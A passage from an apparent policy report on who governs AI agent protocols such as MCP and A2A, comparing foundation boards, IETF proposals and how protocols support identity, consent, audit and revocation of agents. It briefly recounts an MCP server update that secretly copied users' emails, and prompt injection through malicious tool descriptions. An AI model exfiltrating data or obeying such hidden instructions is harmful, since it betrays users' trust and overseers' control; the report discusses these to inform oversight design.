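The Linux Foundation runs similar funds for other technologies. The Cloud Native Computing Foundation (CNCF) hosts software for running cloud services, and the PyTorch Foundation hosts a popular toolkit for building AI models. Neither has a cap on platinum members, and the veto for project donors also appears to be unique to AAIF. Bucknall and colleagues compared how the three fill their boards:

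| Members | AAIF | CNCF | PyTorch Foundation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Platinum | One seat each | One seat each | One seat each |
| Gold | One seat in total | One per five members, up to three | One per three members |
| Silver | None | One per ten members, up to three | One per ten members, up to three |
| Others | None | The chairs of two technical bodies and two elected developers | One associate member and one technical council representative |

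AAIF has 29 gold members and enough silver members to fill the maximum of three silver seats under either CNCF's or PyTorch's formula. Under CNCF's formula, its board would have 18 seats: eight platinum, three gold, three silver and four others. Platinum members would hold 44% of the seats. Under PyTorch's formula, the board would have 22 seats, including nine gold, and platinum members would hold 36%. Platinum members would lose their automatic majority in both cases. These percentages are probably too low, because more companies would have bought platinum seats without a cap, but the seats would then also be spread across more companies.

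CNCF has two other safeguards that AAIF lacks. Its charter lists neutrality as a value and rejects "pay-to-play" decisions. CNCF also has an advisory body for organisations that use its software but do not sell it. An equivalent for agents might include hospitals and banks that use agents built by others.

Projects within the same foundation can also choose their steering committees differently, as Kubernetes and Istio do at CNCF. In Kubernetes, active contributors elect all seven members for two-year terms. Istio allocates nine seats to companies in proportion to their contributions. Its project members then elect four more people, who must come from companies without any of those nine seats.

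PyTorch is closer to MCP because it also has a lead maintainer with the final say, but a supermajority of PyTorch's core maintainers can remove the lead. MCP could adopt that rule without changing how it makes technical decisions.

The IETF has gone further in limiting its leaders' power. Each year it selects ten contributors at random to form a nominating committee. The committee fills senior posts, including seats on the steering group, which approves standards, and the architecture board, which sets long-term technical direction. People can qualify for the draw by attending three of the past five meetings. Most leaders serve two-year terms. If 20 eligible participants sign a petition, the IETF forms a recall committee the same way, and that committee can remove a leader by a three-quarters majority.

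Random selection makes it hard for a company to control who chooses the leadership, although a company with more eligible employees has better odds in the draw. The five companies with the highest combined attendance at 3GPP and the IETF supplied 15% of IETF attendees from 2014 to 2017. If the pool for the draw had the same mix, together they would fill one or two of the ten places in a typical year and win a majority about once in 700 draws.

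Even with random selection for the nominating committee, those five companies held a disproportionate share of the IETF's chair positions. Critics also accuse the IETF of corporate capture and of confrontational working habits that discourage non-profit organisations. Bucknall and colleagues present the IETF as evidence that a technical body can give ordinary participants some power over its leaders, but they do not recommend copying it.

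### Defences of concentrated control

Bucknall and colleagues conclude that many small design choices at MCP and AAIF together concentrate authority in a few companies and their employees. They are concerned that the rules allow lead maintainers to favour their employer's models, block a function that would help a competitor, or refuse to add a security measure that their employer does not want, though they do not claim that anyone is abusing this authority.

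The first defence is that a protocol growing this quickly needs a few people with a consistent plan. Soria Parra (2025) made similar arguments in *Governance Succession and Amendment Procedures*, four days before AAIF's launch. He rejected elections for new leads as "potentially disruptive and slow" and argued that letting every maintainer propose governance changes could destabilise the project. He also considered a 30-day comment period too long when the core maintainers meet every two weeks.

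This is a good argument for letting a small group make technical decisions, as TCP/IP's success against OSI suggests, but a weaker one for appointing those people for life. Allowing core maintainers to remove a lead would not slow down an ordinary release. Bucknall and colleagues point out that, apart from AAIF's three-year startup period, none of these arrangements has an end date. Only the two lead maintainers can start the process of loosening MCP's rules.

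Supporters also emphasise that anyone can contribute. Nalley, an AWS employee who chairs AAIF's board, notes that the technical committee records its meetings and lets anyone observe them. Members of every tier can join AAIF's working groups, which make proposals to the board and the technical committee on subjects such as identity, security and traceability.

At least some outside ideas get into MCP. In January 2026, the project released an extension that lets tools show forms, charts and other interactive displays inside a conversation. Anthropic and OpenAI developed it together, drawing on OpenAI's software and a community project called MCP-UI. This suggests that Anthropic's veto does not keep competitors' ideas out. But Anthropic supported the extension and OpenAI has its own core maintainer, so the example is weaker evidence of what happens when an outsider wants something the leads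 oppose.

Contributing also takes time and technical skill that most people affected by agents do not have. The Center for Democracy & Technology, an advocacy group, and NIST, the US standards agency, have joined AAIF as associate members. They can take part in its activities but cannot vote.

Developers who dislike MCP's leadership can also start a rival version, because the Apache 2.0 licence lets anyone copy and modify the specification and code. The two versions would be identical at first, so existing servers would work with both.

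A rival version of MCP would struggle to gain adoption if it changed something important. Suppose its developers required every server to confirm which person an agent was acting for. Tens of thousands of existing MCP servers would not do this. An agent that enforced the requirement would lose access to them, while one that made an exception would make the requirement optional again. To succeed, the developers would have to persuade many server operators to switch at about the same time.

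Bucknall and colleagues think launching a rival to MCP is probably infeasible, partly because many of the companies that could support one already back MCP through AAIF. Even IBM's separately designed agent protocol lasted only about five months before merging into A2A.

The threat of a rival version probably restrains Anthropic in its dealings with Google, Microsoft and OpenAI, which have enough users to make one viable. But those companies already have platinum seats, and a university group or consumer organisation could not credibly make the same threat. Huawei and Alibaba might be able to establish a rival within China, but the history of TD-SCDMA, China's own 3G technology, suggests that a huge home market is not enough to win adoption abroad.

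## Who takes part in agent work at internet, web, telecom and government bodies

Companies without a seat on the committees that run MCP and A2A can propose agent standards elsewhere. Huawei, Nokia and China Mobile have done so at the IETF, which has no formal membership. Web, telecom and government bodies have also begun work on agents. If many unrelated organisations lead this work and developers end up using the results, premise 1 (that participation is concentrated) is weaker than the seats at the Agentic AI Foundation (AAIF) suggest.

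### Agentproto at the IETF

The IETF's broadest proposal for agents, agentproto, grew out of a side meeting in Montreal in late 2025. IETF's *Agentic AI communications* (2026), a blog post by one of the two organisers, reports 125 people in the room and about as many online. Topics included how agents could find one another, how people could limit what an agent did with their credentials, and how to keep humans in the loop.

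The plan then changed several times. In January 2026, Dave Raggett wrote on a W3C mailing list that the organisers wanted to write a protocol for collaboration between agents and expected to start from an existing one such as A2A. In March, the IETF held a session in Shenzhen to coordinate its agent work with projects at the W3C, 3GPP and the Linux Foundation (Internet Society, *Coordinating Agent To Agent List of efforts (catalist)*, 2026). At that session, Jennings's *AI Protocols* (2026) proposed a scope that included keeping a human in the loop and limited access tokens.

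By June, the proponents had settled on two main products, which *Agent Communication Protocols* (Krishnan, 2026) describes as a protocol for long-lived sessions and a framework for combining that protocol with other building blocks, such as access tokens. "Human in the loop" was no longer a separate item.

The proponents explained the need for sessions with an example much like the trip to New York. A traveller tells her assistant to cancel the hotel but keep the flight. The instruction has to pass through several agents, overtake any large files on the way, and cancel one booking without affecting the other. The proponents argued that ordinary web requests cannot do this, because the web's protocol treats each request separately. Their session protocol would run underneath MCP and A2A and keep track of which messages belong to which task, even if a connection drops or the traveller switches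 from typing to speaking.

On 23 July 2026, they took the plan to a "birds of a feather" session (BoF) in Vienna, a meeting that tests whether the IETF should form a new working group. The chairs asked for eight shows of hands, which IETF's *Minutes — Agent Communication Protocols (agentproto) BoF* (2026) records:

| Question | Yes | No | No opinion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Is the problem well understood, solvable and useful to solve? | 124 | 72 | 14 |
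| Is the need for interoperability clear? | 155 | 30 | 8 |
| Is the IETF the right place? | 158 | 30 | 14 |
| Is the initial scope correct? | 38 | 124 | 40 |
| Are the initial deliverables correct? | 92 | 58 | 49 |
| Should the IETF form a group with this charter? | 154 | 51 | 5 |
| Are you willing to write or review drafts? | 137 | 17 | 40 |
| Are you willing to implement the protocols? | 42 | 28 | 40 |

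Of those who took a side, 75% wanted a working group, but 77% thought its proposed scope was wrong. People apparently wanted the IETF to do something about agents but didn't agree on what. More than three people offered to write or review drafts for every one willing to implement the result, so the resulting standards may not be widely adopted.

The shows of hands were not binding, and the chairs still had to confirm consensus on the mailing list. The shows of hands also counted individuals, so a company with ten employees in the room could raise ten hands. About 210 people answered the question on forming a group. APNIC's *AI, IPv6, and the future Internet at IETF 126* (2026), a blog post from the Asia-Pacific internet address registry, puts attendance for the whole week at 1,230 in person and 672 online, a record.

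Eight people presented the proposal: three from Huawei, two from Cisco, and one each from Nokia, China Mobile and Alibaba. None came from a leading American AI lab such as Anthropic, OpenAI or Google. Two of the three Huawei presenters work for its Canadian company. The affiliations are provisional. The minutes are a draft that one of the chairs compiled with Anthropic's Claude from human notes, the chat and the slides.

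The labs' absence mattered because the sharpest objections concerned their protocols. Santosh Pallagatti asked why the developers of MCP and A2A, which already handle context at scale, would rebuild their work on top of an IETF session. Parisa Foroughi pointed out that A2A already has an identifier that agents working towards the same goal can share. Maxwell Gerber noted that MCP was about to remove its own sessions, which it did five days later. Jonathan Rosenberg, one of the proponents, instead took MCP's difficulties with sessions as evidence that a new protocol was needed.

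Others doubted that this was a job for a protocol. Richard Barnes thought pausing and resuming work looked like a problem for applications, and noted that none of five major internet protocols supports it. Stephen Farrell suggested waiting for a proof of concept, especially for passing complicated permissions safely between agents. Ted Hardie, who was more supportive, wanted to rewrite the charter around carrying context between organisations that do not fully trust each other. He thought this would help developers of MCP and A2A see the work as an addition to their protocols rather than a replacement.

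The area director, the member of the IETF's steering group who oversees the proposal, promised a new mailing list and invited changes to the charter. Someone from the MCP project had already submitted a change, which Dapeng Liu of Alibaba took as a sign that the project was willing to cooperate. In October, another IETF group's charter listed agentproto as an example of related work, which suggests that the effort was still active, but not that the IETF had approved it.

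### DAWN and the discovery of agents

DAWN, the group with the October charter, deals with how agents find each other. Under A2A, the traveller's assistant can fetch a booking agent's Agent Card only if it already has the card's location. With DAWN, it could query a known organisation, such as an airline, for a list of the agents that organisation offers. The response would contain basic public information, such as each agent's type, address, services and protocol.

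Farrel (2026), in *Discovery of Agents, Workloads, and Named entities*, requested a BoF, arguing that decentralised discovery would protect the internet against "dominance by a single or a small number of providers". Its ten proponents were two each from Huawei, Nokia, Infoblox and the consultancy Old Dog Consulting, and one each from Deutsche Telekom and China Mobile. Infoblox sells services based on the Domain Name System (DNS), the internet's directory of names, and its two proponents had already written a proposal for finding agents through DNS. They therefore had both a commercial and a technical interest in the choice of discovery method.

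IETF's *Discovery of Agents, Workloads, and Named entities (DAWN)* (2026) lists speakers from Huawei Canada, China Mobile and Old Dog Consulting for the BoF, which took place two days before agentproto's. Most of the discussion was about how much to leave out, according to the minutes (IETF, 2026). Rosenberg wanted to exclude searches of the whole internet because he considered the problem unsolvable, and Eric Rescorla called discovery at that scale implausible. Muhammad Usama Sardar objected to excluding trust, since some discovered agents may be malicious. Éric Vyncke, the area director, warned against trying to "boil the ocean".

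People also disagreed about using DNS to discover agents. Supporters argued that its existing features could provide a simple form of discovery without a new protocol. APNIC reports that many participants in the IETF's DNS operations group thought DNS should give an agent's location but not a detailed description of its abilities, which would need a standard vocabulary and could increase the number of queries.

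The draft charter then went to the steering group, where one member can hold up a proposal that others support. Roman Danyliw blocked an August version because its limits were unclear. He asked how discovery "between organizations" differed from discovery across the whole internet. He also asked whether a group that only had to "consider" confidentiality and integrity could ignore them.

The approved charter, IETF's *Discovery of Agents With Names* (2026), is more precise on both points. It limits discovery across the public internet to cooperating parties that already have a trust relationship. It requires the group to protect the integrity of discovery information but not its confidentiality, although it encourages the group to use existing protocols for any privacy it needs. The group's work excludes managing agents' identities and evaluating whether to trust them. DAWN may therefore help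 the assistant find a booking agent, but the traveller will need something else to establish who is responsible for that agent.

In August, the IETF announced the proposed DAWN group, with Adrian Farrel and Wes Hardaker as chairs. Hardaker's listed address was at Google, but none of the proponents in the original request were from Google. The company therefore appears to have gained a role in DAWN without leading the campaign for it.

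The week in Vienna also included a BoF on dynamic multi-agent secured collaboration (DMSC). The IETF slides for agentproto describe the BoF as a discussion not meant to form a working group.

### Who is behind the IETF proposals

The proponents of agentproto and DAWN form a small but complete sample of the people who asked the IETF to start these two groups. The requests contain 19 names, but four people appear in both, which leaves 15. The table groups them by email address, and uses the agentproto minutes to identify the two Cisco employees, who gave personal addresses:

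| Employer | Agentproto | DAWN | Different people |
|---|---|---|---|
| Huawei | 3 | 2 | 3 |
| Nokia | 1 | 2 | 2 |
| Cisco | 2 | 0 | 2 |
| Infoblox | 0 | 2 | 2 |
| Old Dog Consulting | 0 | 2 | 2 |
| China Mobile | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Alibaba | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Deutsche Telekom | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Not identified | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Total | 9 | 10 | 15 |

The four organisations with the most proponents account for 60% of them. If the person without an identified employer is counted as a separate organisation, the Herfindahl-Hirschman index is about 1,290, equivalent to about eight organisations of equal size. This is close to the 1,250 for A2A's steering committee and far below MCP's minimum of 3,125. The comparison is loose because committee members can decide what goes into A2A, while proponents can only ask the IETF to begin work.

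The 15 proponents and A2A's committee differ more in which companies are represented than in the index. Chinese companies employ five of the proponents but have no seats on the committee. Huawei, Cisco and Nokia together employ seven of the 15 (47%), much more than their share of past IETF attendance.

With only 15 people, however, one person more or fewer changes a company's share by almost seven percentage points. Email addresses are also weak evidence of who backs a proposal. IETF slides on using AI in standards work warn that "email domain isn't affiliation", and a consultant's address does not reveal the client. The four people who appear on both lists work for Huawei, Nokia and China Mobile, which helps explain why the two proposals have similar backers.

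Counting authors on individual drafts would cover more people but introduce other distortions. IETF's *Agent Communication Protocols (agentproto)* listed 12 related drafts in July 2026, but only ten were different documents because authors had resubmitted two under new names. Large author lists would also skew the count. A draft about agents in 6G networks by Yang, Huang and colleagues names six Huawei employees first, so Huawei would get six entries in a count of authors but only one in a count of documents. Anyone can submit an individual draft, and it has no official standing unless a working group adopts it.

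### Agent protocols at the W3C and Ecma

W3C's *AI Agent Protocol Community Group* has a broader scope than either IETF proposal. It plans to publish specifications for how agents discover one another, describe their abilities, prove their identity, communicate securely and negotiate roles. Its chairs are Gaowei Chang and Song Xu. The group's page does not list their employers.

Anyone may join a W3C community group, but the group has limited authority because its specifications are not official W3C standards.

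Ecma International, which standardises the programming language JavaScript, hosts another agent protocol, the Natural Language Interaction Protocol (NLIP). NLIP began in June 2024 in an open-source consortium called the Enterprise Neurosystem Group. The original working group included researchers from three American universities, the research institute SRI International, IBM and its subsidiary Red Hat.

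The developers of the Natural Language Interaction Protocol defined a first version in October 2024 and decided to turn it into a formal standard. *The Natural Language Interaction Protocol and Standard for AI Agents* (2026) explains that they chose Ecma because it was the closest match for an application-level protocol. Ecma made them a technical working group in December.

Only Ecma's member organisations can take part in its work. The developers kept the original group open to technical people from any organisation and worked in both places. They say this arrangement let them make rapid technical progress while moving towards official approval.

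### 6G and the management of telecom networks

Telecom bodies are interested in agents partly as a way to run networks. *LLM-Powered Agentic AI for 5G/6G Networks* (Ameur, Mekrache and colleagues, 2026) describes a method in which an operator states the result it wants, such as a service with a guaranteed speed of one gigabit per second and very little delay. Software then translates the request into settings for each part of the network, resolves conflicts with other requests, applies the settings and monitors whether the service meets the target. Current standards express such requests in structured data formats, but agents could let staff make them in ordinary language.

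ETSI has a related programme in which software detects, predicts and repairs faults without human intervention. Ameur and colleagues report that the IETF, 3GPP, ETSI and TM Forum (an industry association for telecom operators and their suppliers) all work on these methods, and that the methods overlap. Existing mobile networks also have a controlled gateway through which outside software, which could include agents, can use some of their functions.

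Mobile networks may also carry messages between agents. Lin (2026) reports in *Agent Protocol*, an individual IETF draft, that 3GPP's service requirements group has documented many uses for agents in 6G. The architecture group has agreed that 6G should support communication between agents, but the agreement does not specify a protocol. If 3GPP writes its own, companies such as Huawei, Ericsson and Nokia will have far more influence over it than they have over MCP.

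Some operators may prefer to bring MCP into the network. In *6G*, Soldani, Nahi and colleagues (2026), who all work for the Japanese operator Rakuten Mobile, propose using it to connect agents to the tools engineers use to run the network. They describe two examples from Rakuten's operations. In one, agents diagnose a fault in the radio network, fix it and check that the fix worked. In the other, agents investigate why a voice and multimedia calling service has become unavailable.

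These examples suggest that the idea is practical, but they were not controlled experiments. Soldani and colleagues describe the complete platform as a proposal and leave its security and its integration with lawful interception to future work. TM Forum separately scored Rakuten's energy-saving system 4.0 for autonomy, but that assessment did not cover MCP or the quality of agents' decisions. TM Forum also checks the supporting evidence rather than the network's actual performance.

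If other operators follow Rakuten, MCP's maintainers will make decisions that affect phone networks, whose operators are used to helping write the standards they use. Rakuten's engineers propose that operators keep control by taking responsibility for agents' identities, permissions, records and recovery from mistakes. Operators would then have authority over their own systems but no vote on MCP.

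The ITU is also working on agent standards. At the agentproto BoF, Arnaud Taddei urged participants to draw on its work and not to redefine what others were already defining.

### The American and Chinese government programmes

In February 2026, the US standards agency NIST launched an AI Agent Standards Initiative. According to Bucknall and colleagues, the initiative aims to promote the trusted adoption of agents and to secure "U.S. dominance at the technological frontier". These aims can support each other, since buyers may prefer agents that follow a trusted standard, but they can conflict if the best standard comes from abroad or if an oversight function makes American products slower or more expensive.

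By the time Bucknall and colleagues wrote in October, the initiative had supported two documents: a concept paper on the identity and authorisation of software and AI agents, and a request for comments on agent security. The request dates from January, a month before the initiative's launch. Both documents address subjects on which MCP and A2A leave many choices to developers, but neither sets a standard.

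NIST cannot require companies to follow its recommendations. Its influence comes from its technical reputation, its ability to bring companies together, and government buyers' use of its guidance. If it wants MCP to include a new identity function, it has to persuade the maintainers, like any other outsider.

The China Academy of Information and Communications Technology (CAICT), a research institute under China's industry ministry, is also developing standards specifically for agents. The Chinese government can promote a domestic standard more strongly than NIST can, though two that it promoted, WAPI and TD-SCDMA, gained little adoption abroad.

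Huawei and Tencent already use A2A, and an Alibaba engineer told the agentproto BoF that the company was deploying MCP. These companies have a reason to want Chinese agent standards to stay compatible with the protocols they use. A national standard could still add identity or security rules within China without replacing either protocol.

### Do companies choose the body where they are strongest?

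Companies might be taking their proposals to the body where they have the most influence. American AI and cloud companies dominate decisions about MCP and A2A, while network companies lead the agent proposals at the IETF. None of the five companies that presented agentproto is a platinum member of AAIF, and only one of them, Cisco, had a seat on A2A's steering committee.

A simpler explanation is that each body works on a different layer of technology. Network companies know how to move data between machines, so they would probably lead work on sessions and discovery even if they had as many votes at AAIF as Google. The agentproto slides support this view. They leave discovery to DAWN, identity to WIMSE and permissions to OAuth (both existing IETF groups), and MCP and A2A to the Linux Foundation. APNIC's blogger also describes a possible division into layers, including IPv6 for addresses,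 DNS for names, DAWN for discovery and agentproto for communication.

In *W3C, IETF, and the Emerging Shape of AI Standards*, Flanagan (2026) finds less direct duplication between the W3C and the IETF than many people might expect. Work within the IETF can be just as specialised. One group is developing a way for publishers to state whether AI systems may use their content, while a separate group, Web Bot Auth, is working on how to verify which system is visiting a website.

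If layers explained everything, however, few bodies would be working on the same function. In practice there is a good deal of overlap:

| Function | Main work | Overlapping work |
|---|---|---|
| Finding agents | DAWN at the IETF | A2A's Agent Cards; the W3C community group |
| Identity and permissions | WIMSE and OAuth at the IETF | MCP's authorisation rules; the W3C community group; NIST |
| Sessions and shared context | Agentproto's proposal at the IETF | A2A's context identifiers |
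| Messages between agents | A2A at AAIF | NLIP at Ecma; the W3C community group |
| Running telecom networks | 3GPP, ETSI and TM Forum | The IETF |

Agentproto's history also suggests that companies negotiate the boundaries between layers. In January, its organisers wanted to write a protocol for collaboration between agents, which would have done much of what A2A does. By July, they were proposing a session protocol underneath A2A. A protocol that supports A2A is easier to defend than one that competes with it, and the technology had not changed enough in six months to explain the move.

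The strategic explanation, that each company chooses the venue where it is strongest, fits less well for companies that work in several. Cisco presented agentproto at the IETF, has had a vote on the A2A committee and started AGNTCY, a separate project for connecting agents. IBM had a seat on the same committee and researchers in the group that took NLIP to Ecma. Both companies may be following a different strategy, spreading their work in case they back the wrong standard.

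The reasons groups give for choosing a standards body provide only limited help in identifying venue shopping. NLIP's developers say they chose Ecma because it suited the technology, and their account doesn't suggest they were avoiding a rival. DAWN's proponents said they wanted to stop a few providers from dominating discovery, but a decentralised design would serve that purpose whichever body wrote it. Evidence of venue shopping would be stronger if one body rejected a company's proposal and the company then took it to another with friendlier rules. Huawei did something similar with New IP, which it promoted at both the ITU and the IETF, but agentproto has no comparable record so far.

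Layers probably explain most of the division of work, while existing expertise and commercial interests explain who leads within each layer. Participation in agent standards as a whole is therefore broader than in MCP or A2A alone. Influence is still unequal, because agentproto depends on developers of protocols such as MCP and A2A choosing to build on it, while developers can use those protocols without agentproto. The hundreds of people who discussed an IETF session protocol in Vienna will have little influence over how agents communicate unless the developers of such protocols adopt it.

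## Safety and oversight functions in agent protocols

Protocol authors' choices matter for oversight only if premise 3 is true, that is, if a protocol's content affects how people can oversee agents. One way to test this premise is to list what people need to oversee an agent, then identify which of these a company could provide without support from the protocol.

### Five functions

| Function | What it does | What messages have to carry | What only the model or application can secure |
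|---|---|---|---|
| Identity | Ties an agent to a person or organisation that answers for it | A name that the receiver can check | Accurate records of who owns which agent |
| Limited authority | Restricts what the agent may do, for whom and until when | The limits, in a form the receiver can enforce | Use of the permission for what the person wanted |
| Human consent | Lets a person approve or refuse an action | The question, the answer and evidence of who gave it | A question that the person reads and understands |
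| Audit records | Let people reconstruct what happened | An identifier that links one company's records to another's | Honest, complete and secure logs |
| Interruption or revocation | Stops work in progress or withdraws a permission | A stop order, the work it applies to and a confirmation | An agent that obeys, and a way to undo finished work |

Bucknall and colleagues describe an unofficial MCP server that connected agents to the email service Postmark. It worked properly for 15 versions, and then its developer added code that secretly copied users' emails to an outside server. Users had given it permission to send email, which would have covered the copies too. They also point out that many of MCP's known weaknesses come from the models. A model that follows a malicious instruction hidden in a tool's description does so with valid credentials.

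### What MCP and A2A require

MCP identifies software better than it identifies people. Since July 2026, clients SHOULD identify themselves in every request and servers SHOULD identify themselves in every result, according to Model Context Protocol's *Key Changes* (2026). But the sender fills in this information, so a malicious client can give any name. An access token is better evidence because it comes from a server that the service trusts, often after the user has logged in. Even a token may identify only a user account, and MCP has no required field for the person or company responsible for the agent. A signed A2A Agent Card shows which domain issued it, but not who gave the agent its task.

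MCP's strictest rules concern limited authority, but they apply only to services that use its optional authorization method. Under Model Context Protocol's *Authorization* (2026), a client MUST name the server for which it wants a token, and that server MUST reject tokens meant for any other server and MUST NOT pass the client's token on to another service. A token stolen from the traveller's calendar server should therefore not work at her bank.

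Tokens also carry scopes, which are labels such as `files:read`. Clients SHOULD request only the scopes they need, and a server that refuses a call SHOULD name the missing scope so that the client can request it. Scopes can be much coarser than what a user has in mind. For example, a scope for booking flights does not include the user's budget or dates unless the service has defined a way to express them. A2A requires authorisation checks, and its Go library, documented on pkg.go.dev, has separate errors for callers without valid credentials and callers without permission. The protocol gives agents a common way to refuse a request but does not define common terms for the limits on what a caller may do.

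The Model Context Protocol (MCP) mostly makes recommendations about user consent. Applications SHOULD show which tools the model can use, indicate when it uses one, and display the inputs before sending them, but MCP does not require any particular way of involving the user. One of its few firm rules is that clients MUST treat the labels servers attach to their tools as untrusted unless they come from a trusted server. This makes it harder for a malicious server to avoid a confirmation prompt by describing a dangerous tool as harmless.

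The July release also improved how a server can stop partway through a call to ask a question. Previously, many servers kept a connection open while they waited for a person. According to Agentic AI Foundation guidance, the server now ends its response by asking for input, and the client resends the original request with the answer. In the specification's own example, the reply contains the word "accept" and the requested information but no evidence that a person supplied either, so the server has to trust the host application that one did. A2A can pause a task for authorisation, but it leaves the parties to decide what the approval means.

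MCP recommends that clients log tool use but defines no common format for audit records. The July release deprecated a feature that let servers send log messages to clients, and pointed developers to OpenTelemetry, a widely used open-source monitoring system. Siddique (2026), in *Verifiable Evidence at the MCP Boundary*, notes that information from the old opening handshake now travels with each request. This should make a single logged request easier to interpret. The release also documented a convention for trace identifiers, which each program copies into its next request so that someone can later match up the logs. This helps only if every company passes the identifier on. At the agentproto session in Vienna, Brian Trammell said that the technique works in closed environments but not in open ones.

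Revocation depends largely on systems outside both protocols. An MCP server MUST refuse an invalid or expired token, but it needs a way to detect that a token has become invalid. The standards underlying MCP's authorisation method do not include OAuth's standard for revoking tokens, and MCP's specification does not cover the internal workings of the server that issues them. A2A supports interruption through a `CancelTask` operation, which Google Cloud's *Package lf.a2a.v1* describes as cancelling a task in progress. MCP's 2025 versions let a client ask a server to cancel a call, though the server could ignore the request if it could not stop the work. The July release moved MCP's experimental support for long-running tasks, which people are most likely to want to interrupt, into an optional extension.

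### Withdrawing permission midway through a booking

Suppose the traveller's assistant hands the booking of her New York trip to a travel company's agent over A2A. The booking agent buys the flight and hands the hotel booking, also over A2A, to a hotel company's agent, which uses MCP to reach the reservation system. At 10:10, with the flight ticketed and the hotel still pending, she withdraws permission for the whole trip.

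| Function | What the withdrawal has to transmit | What can go wrong today |
|---|---|---|
| Identity | Proof that the order comes from her, or from someone acting for her | The hotel agent may know only the booking agent |
| Limited authority | Which permissions end, including those passed on to others | Each company may issue its own credentials, with nothing to link them |
| Human consent | Her new decision, its time and the approval it replaces | The parties may disagree about what she originally approved |
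| Audit records | An identifier for the whole trip, and the time of each action | The two tasks have different IDs |
| Interruption or revocation | A stop order to both agents, notice to refuse their credentials, and confirmations | The first agent may not pass the order on |

The assistant can send a `CancelTask` message with the ID of the booking agent's task. It cannot cancel the hotel agent's task directly, because it may have no record of that task. The booking agent has to identify the hotel as part of the same trip and send a second cancellation. Without a confirmation from the hotel agent, nobody upstream can tell whether that agent has stopped or has only lost contact.

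Cancelling the tasks does not revoke the hotel agent's access token. Suppose the agent received a one-hour token at 10:00 and the user withdraws permission at 10:10. If the reservation system checks only the token's signature and expiry time, the token will work for another 50 minutes. If the agent also has a refresh token, which it can exchange for new access tokens, its access could last much longer. The withdrawal therefore has to reach the token issuer, and the reservation system has to check with the issuer or receive a notice. MCP's ban on passing tokens along makes a stolen token less useful, but it also means that a chain of services has several tokens to revoke.

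Retries create another problem. If the connection breaks while the hotel agent is making the reservation, the agent loses the reply and has to send a new request with a new ID, even though the first may already have succeeded. MCP does not itself ensure that a repeated request takes effect only once, according to May 2026 guidance from the US National Security Agency cited in TinyFish's *The Protocol Learned to Stop and Ask*. The traveller could end up with two hotel rooms and a cancellation for only one of them. A stop order cannot undo her flight booking, because the airline has already issued the ticket and a refund depends on its terms.

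The example supports premise 3 for the functions that need other companies' cooperation: recognising a withdrawal, linking records and establishing who is responsible for an agent. Companies could agree on these by contract, but a traveller's assistant will often deal with companies it has not dealt with before. This conclusion is based on what the specifications contain, and a stronger test would compare how quickly real agents stop under different protocols.

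### Who decides what is out of scope

Protocols sometimes lack oversight functions because participants ruled them out. The draft charter for agentproto, the proposed session protocol at the IETF, excluded "AI agent behavioral security" from the group's work. According to the IETF's draft minutes, Altanai Bisht objected. She did not expect a protocol to solve deepfakes, but wanted it to carry audit signals that would help applications detect misuse such as fake calls. Suresh Krishnan, one of the proponents, expected OAuth to handle what an agent is authorised to do and how others learn of that policy.

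Naveed Ihsanullah identified another gap. The agentproto charter listed auditability and independent revocation as reasons for the work, but left identity to the OAuth and WIMSE groups. Their credentials prove who is calling at the time, then expire. An investigator who asks months later who was responsible for an agent needs a lasting record of its owner. DAWN, the IETF group on discovery, also excludes the management of agents' identities. Each exclusion makes sense because a group with a narrow scope is more likely to finish, but together they could leave no group responsible for lasting records of ownership. Most people in the room thought agentproto's scope was wrong, so the charter may still change.

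In a separate proposal, *Agent Use of Delegation and Interaction Traceability (AUDIT)*, Kühlewind (2026) asked the IETF for a session on records that would let investigators reconstruct an agent's actions across several companies, including who started an action, under what authority, and how permissions changed along the way. The three proponents were Mirja Kühlewind of Ericsson, Henk Birkholz of the German research institute Fraunhofer SIT, and Pam Dingle of Microsoft. Microsoft employs an MCP core maintainer and had a seat on A2A's steering committee, so AUDIT has a closer connection to the people who control those protocols than agentproto did. At the agentproto session, Dingle had warned that starting a session is easy but revoking it is hard, especially if the agent is no longer available.

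Kühlewind's request describes an architecture and a common format for audit records. The draft charter in her May message, *New draft on AI Agent Auditing and proposed BoF/WG charter* (2026), adds a deployment guide and extensions to existing protocols, such as HTTP and OAuth. According to the architecture draft, which the IETF hosts, existing audit mechanisms often capture isolated events, whereas an auditor needs to link intent, delegation, authorisation and execution. For the New York trip, the auditor would need to link what the traveller asked for, who handed the work to whom, what each agent was allowed to do and what it booked.

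This chain could break if one part does not use OAuth, a case on which Sweeney (2026) asked for guidance. If the reservation system accepts only an API key that the hotel agent uses for all its customers, the key will not show which customer a booking was for. The May proposal also focuses on auditing. It would help prove that the traveller withdrew permission at 10:10, but another mechanism would have to deliver the stop order.

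The AUDIT session took place at the IETF's November 2026 meeting in San Francisco. Kühlewind was scheduled to explain how auditing differs from logging and to discuss privacy. Other speakers covered individual users, companies setting up cloud services, and conversations by voice and text. The agenda set aside half an hour for the scope and charter and ten minutes for questions to the attendees. It is not yet clear how the attendees answered or whether the IETF will form a working group. Like agentproto, AUDIT would need the developers of MCP and A2A to use its results.

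### What it costs to add security late

If a protocol leaves out an oversight function, its authors can add it later, but the internet's history suggests that getting people to adopt the addition is often harder than writing it. HTTPS, which encrypts web connections, spread slowly after the IETF standardised it because website owners had to buy a certificate and complete a set-up that even experts found difficult. Owners also often gained little from it, because visitors could use their sites without encryption.

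Bucknall and colleagues attribute the eventual move to HTTPS to three things outside the protocol. A service called Let's Encrypt made certificates cheaper and easier to get, browsers began to warn people about insecure websites, and the US government required all federal websites to support HTTPS by the end of 2016.

DNSSEC, which adds signatures to DNS so that a computer can check that an address really comes from the domain's owner, has done worse. It dates from 2005, and adoption is still below 10%. Signatures achieve little unless many domains have them and many computers check them. This may affect DAWN, which has to protect the integrity of information about agents. If the group builds on DNS, it will have to rely on DNSSEC, which few domains use, or find another way to protect that information.

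MCP has already had to replace one of its security rules. Before an application can get an access token, the server that issues tokens has to identify it. From March 2025, MCP relied on Dynamic Client Registration, in which the application sends its details to the server and receives an ID. Those details include a web address. After the user logs in, the browser returns to that address with a code that the application exchanges for a token. Many developers of MCP servers lacked the expertise to implement Dynamic Client Registration safely.

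Zhou and colleagues found flaws in 96.6% of the servers they tested, all of which ran remotely and implemented authorisation. Some flaws allowed attackers to intercept the login code, although the figure does not measure how often anyone exploited them. Careless developers are unlikely to be the whole explanation for flaws this common, and the rule itself was probably too hard to follow.

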